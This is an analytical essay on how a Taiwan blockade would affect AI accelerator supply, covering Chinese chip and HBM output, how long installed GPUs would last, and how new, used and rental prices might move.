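Many of these wafers will be wasted. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report that only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips are usable, compared with around 70% at SK hynix. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use HBM3E, but in tests CXMT's version performed more like the older HBM3. In late October, CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. Chinese accelerator designers are so short of memory that Huawei, Cambricon and two others raised their prices by 20–50% in September 2026.

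Huawei uses less HBM by selling the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor dies. The 950DT has HBM, or something close to it, and can move 4 terabytes of data a second. The 950PR moves only 1.6 terabytes a second and probably uses memory similar to the kind in phones. It is meant for the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but moves less data than writing the answer. Phone-type memory is much easier for CXMT to make, so Huawei could produce more 950PRs if HBM ran short in a blockade.

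### Output in H100-equivalents

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Their combined computing power would equal that of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will produce. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's output would be only 6% of Nvidia's.

Much of Huawei's output still depends on foreign parts. About 430,000 of the accelerators are 910Cs with foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before American controls took effect or smuggled in later. Another 80,000 are 950DTs with smuggled memory. Without these accelerators, Huawei would have 750,000 950PRs and 240,000 950DTs, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s.

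| Huawei's output | Memory counted | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Chinese HBM only | 0.12 |
| 2026 | Chinese HBM and phone-type memory | 0.5 |
| 2026 | All sources, including stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 0.88 |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM only | About 1 |
| 2030 | Chinese HBM only, optimistic case | 12–18 |

The estimate for 2030 is much less reliable than the others. It assumes that China starts 2 million memory wafers a month, well above one forecast of 1.4 million, and uses 30% of them for HBM. It also assumes that Huawei's accelerators double in speed with every generation.

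Other Chinese designers add a little to Huawei's output. Cambricon is targeting 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but it has to compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and also needs HBM. If the new chips performed like its earlier ones, they would equal about 130,000 H100s. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production, which implies a national total of roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

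### How good Huawei's chips are

Published comparisons of the Ascend 950 with Nvidia's chips differ, probably because they use different arithmetic precisions. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR between the H100 and the faster H200, while Epoch AI rates it at about half an H100. With 8-bit numbers, the 950 does about half as many operations a second as an H100. With 4-bit numbers, which the H100 does not support, it does about as many as the H100 does with 8-bit numbers. The 950 may therefore come close to an H100 when serving models that work well at 4 bits, but the lower rating is a safer guide for training.

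Accelerators also tend to do worse in practice than on paper. Huawei's 910C is nominally worth 0.77 of an H100, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed about 60% as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run.

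Huawei makes up for weak chips partly by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 accelerators, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, but it draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. Huawei runs a data centre in Inner Mongolia with a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has more computing power than all the accelerators Huawei will make in 2026.

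Huawei plans to release two versions of its next chip, the Ascend 960, in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI expects the gap between Huawei's best chip and Nvidia's to widen from about 7 times to 17.5 times by then. But that forecast depends on Nvidia still having access to TSMC's newest processes. If a blockade left Nvidia with only Blackwell dies from Arizona, Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, could come close to matching them.

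### What China would lose

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting chips from every known source, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Likely effect of a blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Foreign providers could end access at once |
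| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Existing chips stay; production continues if parts last |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Existing chips stay; new supply stops |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million | Existing chips stay; new supply nearly stops |

Rented computing is the only part of China's present supply that other countries could cut off without touching anything in China. Much of it is in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies use Nvidia chips that they couldn't legally import. Host countries might hesitate to expel a large customer, but the US government could put pressure on cloud providers and the American companies that supply them. The amount of computing China rents is very uncertain because providers don't disclose who rents their chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives lower and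 upper bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

China would lose few legal imports of accelerators if a blockade began soon. Nvidia's legal sales there had fallen almost to zero by 2026, and its plans to export the H200 remained uncertain.

Smuggling brings in more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total compute. A blockade of Taiwan would soon leave smugglers with little to sell.

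Taiwan may restrict this trade even without a war. Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (June 2026) reported that the government was considering controls on sales of powerful AI chips to all customers in China. Unauthorised exports of these chips weren't a crime under Taiwanese law, so the authorities who detained suspected smugglers in May had to accuse them of falsifying documents. The new controls would let prosecutors charge suspects with the smuggling itself.

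China has also depended on dies made abroad. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC despite American controls, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) blames TSMC for failing to make basic checks on its customer. Huawei used many of these dies in the 910C, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's remaining stocks of foreign dies and memory to run out in 2026. A later blockade would therefore do little to reduce Huawei's supply further.

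Alibaba and ByteDance could lose more if foreign foundries were still making their chips when a blockade began. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would bar both companies and Huawei from using foreign foundries. It would force them to switch to domestic production in peacetime and add to the demand for SMIC's wafers. A Council on Foreign Relations article on the proposal argues that Beijing would be unlikely to cut its companies off from TSMC if its real aim were to seize TSMC's capacity. That seems right, but the rule would also make sense if Beijing expected a war to destroy that capacity.

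Foreign tools would matter more for China's later production than for its output in the first months. SMIC and CXMT would keep the machines they already had, and *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that it would be hard to stop Chinese production without bombing the fabs. But those machines need spare parts and maintenance, and CXMT needs many more of them to increase its HBM output as planned, including tools that cut channels through memory dies, fill the channels with copper and thin the wafers. Most of the leading suppliers are American or Japanese.

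China may be able to replace some of these tools. It makes its own machines for polishing and bonding wafers, and in late 2025 it bought 45% of what Besi, a leading maker of chip-bonding machines, sold. So existing lines could probably keep running for a while, but the estimates for 2028 and 2030 would be much too high if a wartime embargo stopped CXMT from expanding.

### New chips and working chips

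China's share of the world's accelerators can mean its share of new chips or of all chips in use, and a blockade would affect the two very differently.

Published figures for China's share of working chips vary because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. Its world total also covers only the largest designers, so it omits Cambricon and other small Chinese makers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's figure for China is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 14% of its world total of 20 million, but more than a third of China's compute in that figure is outside the country. The 10% figure is the most useful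 for studying a blockade, because China might then have only the chips on its own territory.

The worked example for the rest of the world, in which Taiwan's output disappears at the start of 2027, can be extended to China. In the example, non-Chinese plants finish the equivalent of 0.7 million Blackwell GPUs in the first year and 6 million in the third, each worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The world fleet starts at 50 million H100-equivalents, of which China has 10%. This total includes the 20 million in use at the end of 2025, the 23 million Nvidia is adding in 2026, and several million more from Google and others. No chips wear out.

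The example bases China's production on Epoch AI's estimates for domestic HBM, and adds phone-type memory and chips from other Chinese designers. The 2029 figure is a guess that assumes rapid growth.

| Millions of H100-equivalents | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips made in China | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| New chips made elsewhere | 30 | 1.8 | 8 | 15 |
| **China's share of new chips** | **4%** | **36%** | **20%** | **25%** |
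| **China's share of working chips** | **10%** | **11%** | **13%** | **16%** |

China's share of new chips increases ninefold in the first year, even though its output falls slightly, because production everywhere else collapses. Its share of working chips hardly changes because the world adds only 2.8 million H100-equivalents to a fleet of 50 million. Even if no other country made any accelerators in 2027, China's share of working chips would rise only to 12%.

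### Whether capturing TSMC's sites would help

China probably couldn't run captured TSMC fabs for long without foreign engineers, parts and materials, as the case for a stall assumes. Even if it could, the fabs would do little to relieve its main shortage, which is HBM. TSMC doesn't make HBM, and SMIC can already produce processor dies in fairly large numbers. TSMC's dies would be better than SMIC's, but China would have too little memory to turn many of them into accelerators. Micron's memory plants in Taiwan might be more useful to China than TSMC's fabs, though they also rely on foreign suppliers.

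China would gain less from capturing TSMC's packaging plants than it might appear, because it is already strong in packaging. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience with simpler methods, and Huawei's suppliers already package Ascend chips. The captured lines would be better suited to large accelerators than China's own, but China would still have to obtain the HBM those accelerators need.

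The most useful things to capture might be finished accelerators and stored memory. At the 2026 rate of about 14 million Blackwell-equivalents a year, more than 2 million GPUs are in the final eight weeks of production at any time. If Chinese forces seized a fifth of them in working order, China would gain about a million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as its own factories produce in a year. The gain would come only once, and Taiwan could ship or destroy the stock first.

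### Which conditions favour China or America

The argument that China would gain on America is strongest when comparing new chips and assuming the blockade starts soon. If it started in 2029, when more packaging plants outside Taiwan should be open, other countries could make three times as much as China even in the first year.

China would take the lead in total compute only under much more extreme conditions. If no other country made any accelerators from 2027 to 2030, while China followed the growth in the example and then made 15 million H100-equivalents in 2030, the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range, China would end the decade with 28 million. The United States would still have the roughly 36 million it started with, which was 72% of the fleet at the time, if none of those chips had worn out.

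American companies would keep a larger lead if foreign suppliers stopped selling chipmaking tools to China, if CXMT's yields stayed low, or if cloud providers cut off Chinese customers. China would do better if it had bought large numbers of H200s before the blockade, or if Japan and the Netherlands kept supplying its fabs. A settlement that gave China HBM from South Korea would probably help it more than controlling TSMC's fabs would.

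Losses to the wider economy could also limit what China spends on AI. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. Most of that exposure comes from industries such as electronics and cars, so Chinese AI companies wouldn't necessarily lose 2.7 times as many accelerators. But factory closures might make it harder for the government to pay for new memory plants, and the army might want some of the chips.

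## How long the accelerators already installed would last

The United States could stay ahead of China for years after losing Taiwan's chips because most of the world's accelerators are already in American data centres. But that lead, and any AI progress made without new chips, would last only as long as the installed accelerators kept working.

### The size and age of the fleet

By the end of 2025, the world had bought accelerators equivalent to about 20 million H100s, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of them were running, because new chips take time to install. The equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in use if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

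The fleet has grown since then. Li found in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Growth at that rate throughout 2026 would bring total sales to about 52 million H100-equivalents, close to the 50 million assumed in the worked example of China's share. Perhaps 10 million of those would not yet be installed at the start of 2027, so the working fleet would keep growing for a few months after Taiwan's last shipment.

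Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's unit sales by dividing the company's revenue from AI hardware by estimated prices. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Its estimates for Google's TPUs start from Google's payments to Broadcom, which handles their production. Its figures for Amazon's chips are the least certain.

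Most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. If the same were true for the whole fleet, the 50 million estimate would have a range of 33 to 75 million. The estimates also leave out some smaller brands, which probably provide less than 10% of the world's AI compute, and they don't subtract chips that have broken or been thrown away.

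H100-equivalents measure how many 8-bit calculations a chip can theoretically do per second, so they are a poor guide to its memory and its connections to other chips, which both matter a great deal for serving models. Li found that capacity for serving AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Estimates in H100-equivalents would therefore understate how much serving capacity the world would lose without new chips.

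The long-run growth rate is higher than the recent one. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of that work, gives a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. The average includes an exceptional year, 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold after the success of ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that they have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

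Because of such rapid growth, most of the installed computing power is new. Epoch AI's sales figures total only about 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2022 and 2023 combined. In a fleet of 50 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2027, about 60% of the computing power would be less than a year old, and only about 3% would be more than three years old.

Epoch AI can ignore retired chips when it estimates the world's total AI compute because old chips provide so little of it. If every A100 sold since the start of 2022 stopped working tomorrow, the world would lose less than 1% of its AI compute. In a long blockade, though, the whole fleet would grow old at about the same time.

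### Why owners replace chips that still work

Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia data-centre chip at three to six years. However, operators retire many chips that still work, because newer ones would do more computing with the same electricity and floor space.

A company that is short of power can get three and a half times as much computing by replacing its A100s with Blackwell GPUs. Based on the server power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), one megawatt can run about 1,230 A100s, which together do the work of 390 H100s, or about 545 Blackwell GPUs in Nvidia's standard racks, which do the work of 1,380 H100s.

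In a blockade, an owner of old chips would have nothing to replace them with, but they would still be worth running. Judging by Epoch AI's figures for the H100, adjusted for power and speed, an A100 would use about $640 of electricity a year and could bring in roughly $4,700 in rent, even if the shortage didn't raise rents.

In their accounts, companies spread the cost of a server over the number of years they expect to use it. In January 2025, Amazon cut that period from six years to five for some of its servers, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its own from five years to five and a half. These changes did not affect how long the machines could run. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) lists obsolescence and uncertain resale values among the risks to investors in data centres. A blockade would reduce both risks, since there would be few newer chips to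 make the old ones obsolete.

Older chips give some idea of how long accelerators can last. Nvidia began shipping the A100 in June 2020, and cloud companies were still renting it out more than five years later. Microsoft rented out an earlier Nvidia chip, the V100, from 2018 until September 2025. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said in November 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were in full use.

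Some accelerators clearly last seven years or more, but these cases don't show how many others broke sooner. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 41,208 A100s in the clusters it tracks, against 460,904 Hopper GPUs, and describes the A100s as a legacy fleet. But its count is less than 5% of the about 900,000 A100s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2022 and 2023 alone, and many of the rest may be in clusters too small for the index to track.

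### How often accelerators fail

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times, or about once every three hours.

| Cause | Interruptions | Where replacements come from |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | Nearly all packaged in Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | 72 | Sealed into the GPU package, so usually a whole new GPU |
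| Other GPU faults | 48 | As above, if a reset or repair fails |
| Software bugs | 54 | No parts needed |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | Switch chips mostly from TSMC; many optical parts from Chinese companies |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | Varies |
| Power supplies | 3 | Often Taiwanese companies with factories elsewhere |
| Everything else | 27 | Varies |

Faulty GPUs and memory caused 220 of the interruptions. At that rate, such faults would affect about 9% of the GPUs in a year. The share lost for good would probably be lower, because a GPU that stops a training run often works again after a reset or repair. New clusters also tend to have more faults in their first months, because weak parts fail early.

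Failure rates vary widely even within one company. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis et al., 2024) covers two Meta clusters with about 24,000 A100s between them. One had 6.5 failures per thousand days of server operation and the other had 2.3, which means an eight-GPU server failed about 2.4 times a year in the first cluster and 0.9 times in the second. Most of these failures can't have been permanent, or the first cluster would soon have had few working servers left.

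A few unreliable servers caused many of the failed jobs. When Meta's engineers removed about 40 servers that kept failing, the share of large jobs that failed fell from 14% to 4%. Operators in a blockade could do the same, and move the unreliable servers to small jobs instead of scrapping them. Server failures disrupt serving a model less than training one, because a failed server interrupts only the requests it is handling, and other servers can take over.

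Newer chips can be less reliable in some ways. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), by Cui and colleagues, compared A100s and H100s over two and a half years on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Each H100 had memory errors 3.2 times as often as each A100, although its other critical hardware was more reliable. Blackwell GPUs have more than twice as much memory as the original H100, so they have more memory that can fail.

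The most worrying case is an older supercomputer, Titan, which began work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in 2012 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. Its GPUs failed so often that the laboratory replaced half of them between 2015 and 2017 (Zimmer et al., *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, 2018). Losing half of a fleet in two years equals an annual failure rate of about 29%.

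One bad generation doesn't show that such failures are typical, and the V100s and old TPUs seem to have lasted much better. But Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and most of them are recent. If Blackwell had a flaw that appeared only after four years, a large part of the fleet would fail at around the same time, with no replacements available.

A permanent loss of 5–10% of installed accelerators a year therefore seems a reasonable guess for the first few years of a blockade. The guess is less reliable after that, because nobody has yet run accelerators as dense and hot as Blackwell for five years.

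### Repairs without Taiwan

Spare GPUs would be the hardest parts to get, because almost every one goes through a Taiwanese packaging plant. Technicians couldn't replace a failed memory stack, because removing it would probably ruin the processor. Some memory faults are less serious, because the chip can switch from damaged rows to spare ones.

Cheaper parts could also be hard to replace. Most servers contain a small management chip that lets operators start, monitor and repair them remotely. The leading supplier, ASPEED, is Taiwanese and has TSMC make its chips. These chips don't need a leading-edge process, so another foundry could make a substitute, but only after someone had redesigned the chip and tested new software for it. Fans, pumps and power supplies would be easier to replace. Many of their makers are Taiwanese but have factories in China and Southeast Asia, and other manufacturers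 can make similar parts.

Until new parts arrived, operators could repair some servers with working parts from other broken ones. Suppose a tenth of GPUs have failed at random and a job needs servers with all eight GPUs working. Only 43% of servers would qualify (0.9⁸), but moving working GPUs between the incomplete servers could raise that share to almost 90%.

Taking parts from broken machines works well for H100s, which plug into the server's main board as separate modules. It is harder with Nvidia's standard Blackwell racks, where two GPUs and a CPU share a board. If one GPU fails, the working one may have to come out too, although a specialist workshop could perhaps save it. The five largest hyperscalers, which owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 according to Epoch AI, would have plenty of broken machines to take parts from, but a university with ten servers would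 not.

Operators could also reduce wear on their chips by setting a lower power limit, which most data-centre GPUs allow. Heat and repeated changes of temperature wear out solder joints and other connections. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation and found that a GPU's reliability depended strongly on how well the cooling system removed its heat.

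Running accelerators more gently would make sense only if owners expected a long enough shortage. Suppose a lower power limit cut output by 5% and reduced annual failures from 10% to 5%. After one year, the power-limited fleet would have slightly more capacity than a fleet at full power. After three years, it would have 81% of its original capacity, compared with 73% at full power. An owner who expected the blockade to end within months would have little reason to limit power.

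### Lost machines and lost growth

To see how much wear alone would matter, suppose that no country makes any accelerators after the start of 2027. If a fraction f of the working chips fails permanently each year, (1 − f)ᵗ of the fleet is left after t years. In the last two rows of the table, every chip instead works until a fixed age and then stops.

| Share of computing power still working | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
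|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of chips fail each year | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 10% of chips fail each year | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| Every chip lasts six years | Nearly 100% | 97% | 60% |
| Every chip lasts three years | Over 80% | 0% | 0% |

The three-year row is very pessimistic, because many A100s and V100s have lasted longer. With a six-year life, the fleet would hardly shrink for the first three years, but the chips bought in 2026 would all stop working during 2032. Real chips would fail more gradually, though probably faster as they aged.

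The fleet would have grown enormously over the same period if supply had continued. The next table shows its size relative to a fleet of 50 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2027, assuming no chips fail.

| Size of the fleet without a blockade | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 3.3 times a year | 3.3 | 11 | 36 |
| Growth of 2.5 times a year | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 |
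| Yearly production stays at its 2026 level | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

If 10% of accelerators failed each year, the world would lose about 14 million H100-equivalents in three years. If the stock had instead grown 3.3-fold each year, it would have gained about 1,750 million in that time, roughly 130 times as many.

The past growth rate probably wouldn't have continued for so long, even in peacetime. A fleet 36 times as large would equal 1.8 billion H100s and, if built from Blackwell servers, would need about 1,300 gigawatts of electricity, excluding cooling. Van Nieuwerburgh expects American developers to complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. Other countries are building too, and later chips will use less power for the same work, but these seem unlikely to close a gap that large by 2030.

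Money would be another limit. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies should exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than all the cash from their operations. Epoch AI thinks this spending could not keep doubling each year unless AI made the whole economy grow much faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

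The comparison holds even without rapid growth in production. If factories had kept making 30 million H100-equivalents a year, they would have added 90 million in three years, more than six times what a 10% failure rate would remove. Failures would matter more than the chips never made only if peacetime production had fallen by more than four-fifths.

Some production would survive a blockade. In the earlier worked example, China and the rest of the world together make 2.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, 10 million in 2028 and 20 million in 2029. If 5% of chips failed each year, production would slightly exceed losses in 2027, and the fleet would reach about 75 million by the end of 2029. If 10% failed each year, the fleet would shrink to 48 million in 2027, then grow to about 68 million by the end of 2029.

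The chips bought in 2026 would be six years old in 2032. By then, on the same assumptions, factories outside Taiwan and China would be making about 30 million H100-equivalents a year, enough to replace all the chips bought in 2026 within about a year. If most of those chips failed after four years, the new factories would need much longer to replace them.

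## What would happen to accelerator prices

In a long blockade, the supply of new accelerators would almost stop, while those already installed would keep running. The price of a new chip could therefore rise much faster than the rent on an installed one, and customers with long contracts might keep paying the old rent for years. But a financial crash could push prices down for a while.

### Four prices

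Most new accelerators go to large customers, who agree on prices with the chip designer months before delivery. *The Architecture of the Future*, from the investment newsletter Temple 8, put the price of a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, at about $40,000 in late 2025. A blockade would probably have little effect on prices in signed contracts, but the chips would arrive late or not at all, and prices in the next contracts would be much higher.

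Smaller buyers get new chips from resellers, who can change their prices overnight. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found single H100 cards on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, when the design was nearly four years old. Spheron rents out GPUs, so it has some interest in making ownership look expensive, but these are at least open-market prices.

Accelerators are also sold used. In theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, describes selling certified, refurbished GPUs. Public data on used prices is sparse, so most of what follows about them is inference.

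The fourth price is the rent for an hour of a chip's time. Even for one model of chip, this price depends on how it is measured. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), renters were paying smaller cloud companies $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, while the median advertised rent was $3.53.

Rents also depend on contract length. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the market into short rentals of up to three months, contracts of up to about three years, and deals of four or five years. AI laboratories dominate the longest deals, which can each cover tens of thousands of GPUs. A blockade would raise rents for a start-up that rents by the month long before it affected a laboratory with four years left on its contract.

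### The 59% estimate

*U.S. Exposure to the Taiwanese Semiconductor Industry*, a 2023 working paper by Lin Jones and colleagues at the US International Trade Commission, estimates that losing Taiwan's chips would raise the price of logic chips in the United States by up to 59%. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, describes the 59% as the extra that American producers would pay for these chips after a war, natural disaster or trade barrier severely disrupted trade with Taiwan.

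The estimate depends on how much supply would disappear and how much of it American fabs could replace. Taiwan makes 44.2% of the logic chips the United States imports. Jones and colleagues assumed that American fabs could raise their output by 5% at most, because a new fab costs about $30 billion and nobody can open one at short notice. In a model of this kind, the price rises until demand falls to match the remaining supply.

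If supply fell by 44.2% and the price rose by 59%, that would imply that each 1% increase in price reduces purchases by roughly 1.3%. This estimate leaves out American production and extra imports from other countries. Including them would make the loss of supply smaller, so the same 59% price rise would imply that buyers are less sensitive to price.

The 59% is an average for all logic chips, including those in cars and washing machines, not a forecast for accelerators. The United States would lose less than half of its imports of logic chips, whereas in the earlier worked example the world outside China loses 95% of its accelerator production in the first year.

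Chip costs are also a small part of an accelerator's price. If all of Nvidia's costs of about $10,000 on a $40,000 GPU rose by 59%, the increase would be $5,900, or about 15% of the selling price. Buyers competing for the few remaining GPUs could push the price up far more.

Finally, the estimate covers only American prices, while companies worldwide would be looking for replacement chips. *Taiwan—The Silicon Island* (Jones and Krulikowski, 2024) reports that 58% of Taiwan's semiconductor exports in 2022 went to China and Hong Kong. In a blockade, manufacturers there would want chips from some of the same Korean and American fabs as everyone else, though sanctions might keep them from buying any.

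### How a shortage sets the price

The elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly buyers react to a change in price. A 1% price increase reduces the quantity they want by about 1% when e is 1 and by about 2% when e is 2.

If the price elasticity of demand, e, is the same at every price, the quantity that buyers want is proportional to P^(−e), where P is the price. If supply falls to a fraction s of its old level, the price must rise until buyers want only that fraction of the old quantity, so the old price is multiplied by s^(−1/e).

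| Price compared with before | e = 2 | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% of supply remains | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 10% of supply remains | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |

The 38% row uses Bloomberg Economics' estimate that the world would lose 62% of its most advanced logic chips. The 10% row is closer to what would happen to new accelerators in the first year or so. By the third year of the worked example, production outside China recovers to about 43% of its 2026 level, so the 38% row would then be closer.

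The largest of these multiples are impossible in practice. If buyers paid 100 times as much for a tenth of the chips, they would spend ten times as much in total. The largest technology companies were already investing more than their operations brought in, and they couldn't find ten times as much. Buyers would have to give up long before prices rose that far, so the elasticity, e, would rise with the price. At an elasticity of 1, total spending would stay the same, and with a tenth of the chips, a $40,000 GPU would cost $400,000.

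Even that is probably too high, because the formula assumes new accelerators have no substitutes. They would compete with all the chips already in data centres. Nobody would pay $400,000 for a new GPU if a slightly older one that did the same work cost $100,000.

For rents, the formula works better if s is the whole fleet's computing capacity as a fraction of what people would want at the old rent. The fleet would hardly shrink at first, but demand has been growing fast. By Li's estimate, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, yet rents for most chips rose. If demand grew 2.6-fold over the next year while the fleet stayed the same size, s would fall to 1/2.6, or about 38%, which is coincidentally the same fraction as in Bloomberg's estimate. Rents would then be 1.6, 2.6 or nearly 7 times as high, depending on the elasticity.

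Accelerators already sold but not yet installed would soften the increase. They would make up perhaps a fifth of all those sold by the start of 2027, and installing them would make the running fleet a quarter larger. Rents after a year would then be about 1.4, 2.1 or 4.3 times as high. A war would probably also slow the growth of demand.

Sources differ on the elasticity of demand. SemiAnalysis called demand "relatively inelastic (for now)" in early 2026, arguing that if AI tools return 5 to 10 times what they cost, rents can rise a long way before customers cut back. The firm knows the market well and arranges some rental deals itself, but it also benefits when buyers feel urgency. ITIF (2025), arguing against tariffs on chips, cites research that found purchases of information technology fall considerably when prices rise, which suggests an elasticity above 1.

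The two views probably apply to different periods. A company whose programmers rely on AI agents will pay the higher rent at first. Over a year or two, it can use smaller models, stop giving the agents low-value tasks, and make its software less wasteful. The elasticity could therefore start below 1 and end well above it, which would make rents jump early in a blockade and rise more slowly afterwards.

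### Why used chips could rise faster than rents

A used accelerator is worth the rent it will earn over the rest of its life. Owners normally expect that rent to fall as faster chips arrive, but a blockade would keep most of those chips from arriving.

Suppose a used chip will work for five years and earn $10,000 in rent, after running costs, in its first year. The renter pays at the start of each year, and the buyer discounts future income by 10% a year because money later is worth less than money now. If rent after running costs falls by 30% a year, the second year brings in $7,000, which is worth $7,000 ÷ 1.1, or about $6,400, today. Adding up the discounted income from all five years gives the price a buyer should be willing to pay.

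| What the buyer expects | Value of the chip today |
|---|---|
| Rent falls 30% a year | $24,600 |
| Rent stays level, but the chip has a 10% chance of failing each year | $34,800 |
| Rent stays level | $41,700 |
| Rent rises 30% a year | $71,800 |

The first year's rent is $10,000 in every row. If buyers stopped expecting rents to fall, the chip's price would rise by 69% even if current rents didn't change. If rents also doubled and then stayed level, the chip would be worth $83,400, or 3.4 times as much as before. A Blackwell GPU that sold for $40,000 before the blockade might then sell for about $135,000 on the open market, still far below the $400,000 that the simple formula gives for new chips.

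A yearly fall of 30% is a reasonable guess for normal times. In the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the average H100 rent across the cloud market fell by about 34% a year between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. Rents on one-year contracts fell by roughly 21% a year from the first half of 2023.

Prices that depend so much on expectations can also collapse. A buyer might pay $41,700 in the belief that rents will stay level. If a peace settlement then came after a year and rents started falling by 30% a year again, the chip's remaining four years would be worth about $16,100 instead of $34,900. Careful buyers would allow for this risk by offering less, and rumours of a settlement could move used prices sharply while rents hardly changed.

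### Evidence from past shortages

The shortage of gaming GPUs from 2020 to 2022 fits this pattern. Nvidia set a list price of $699 for its RTX 3080 in September 2020, but by the following spring resellers were often charging two or three times as much. Many of the buyers were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so they could work out what a card would earn each day and bid accordingly. Ethereum's price collapsed in 2022, and that September the network stopped using GPUs. Miners sold their cards, and used 3080s were soon available for less than the original list price.

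The official price barely moved in those two years, while the resale price rose and fell with expected earnings. Nvidia's production didn't collapse, so the episode shows only how prices react to a surge in demand. A blockade would add a huge loss of supply.

H100 rental prices cover a longer period, and the H100 is an accelerator. The table uses data from SemiAnalysis, whose composite index combines prices from many cloud companies and gives the most weight to hyperscalers. The contract column shows the range of the middle half of prices.

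| H100 rent per hour | Composite index | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
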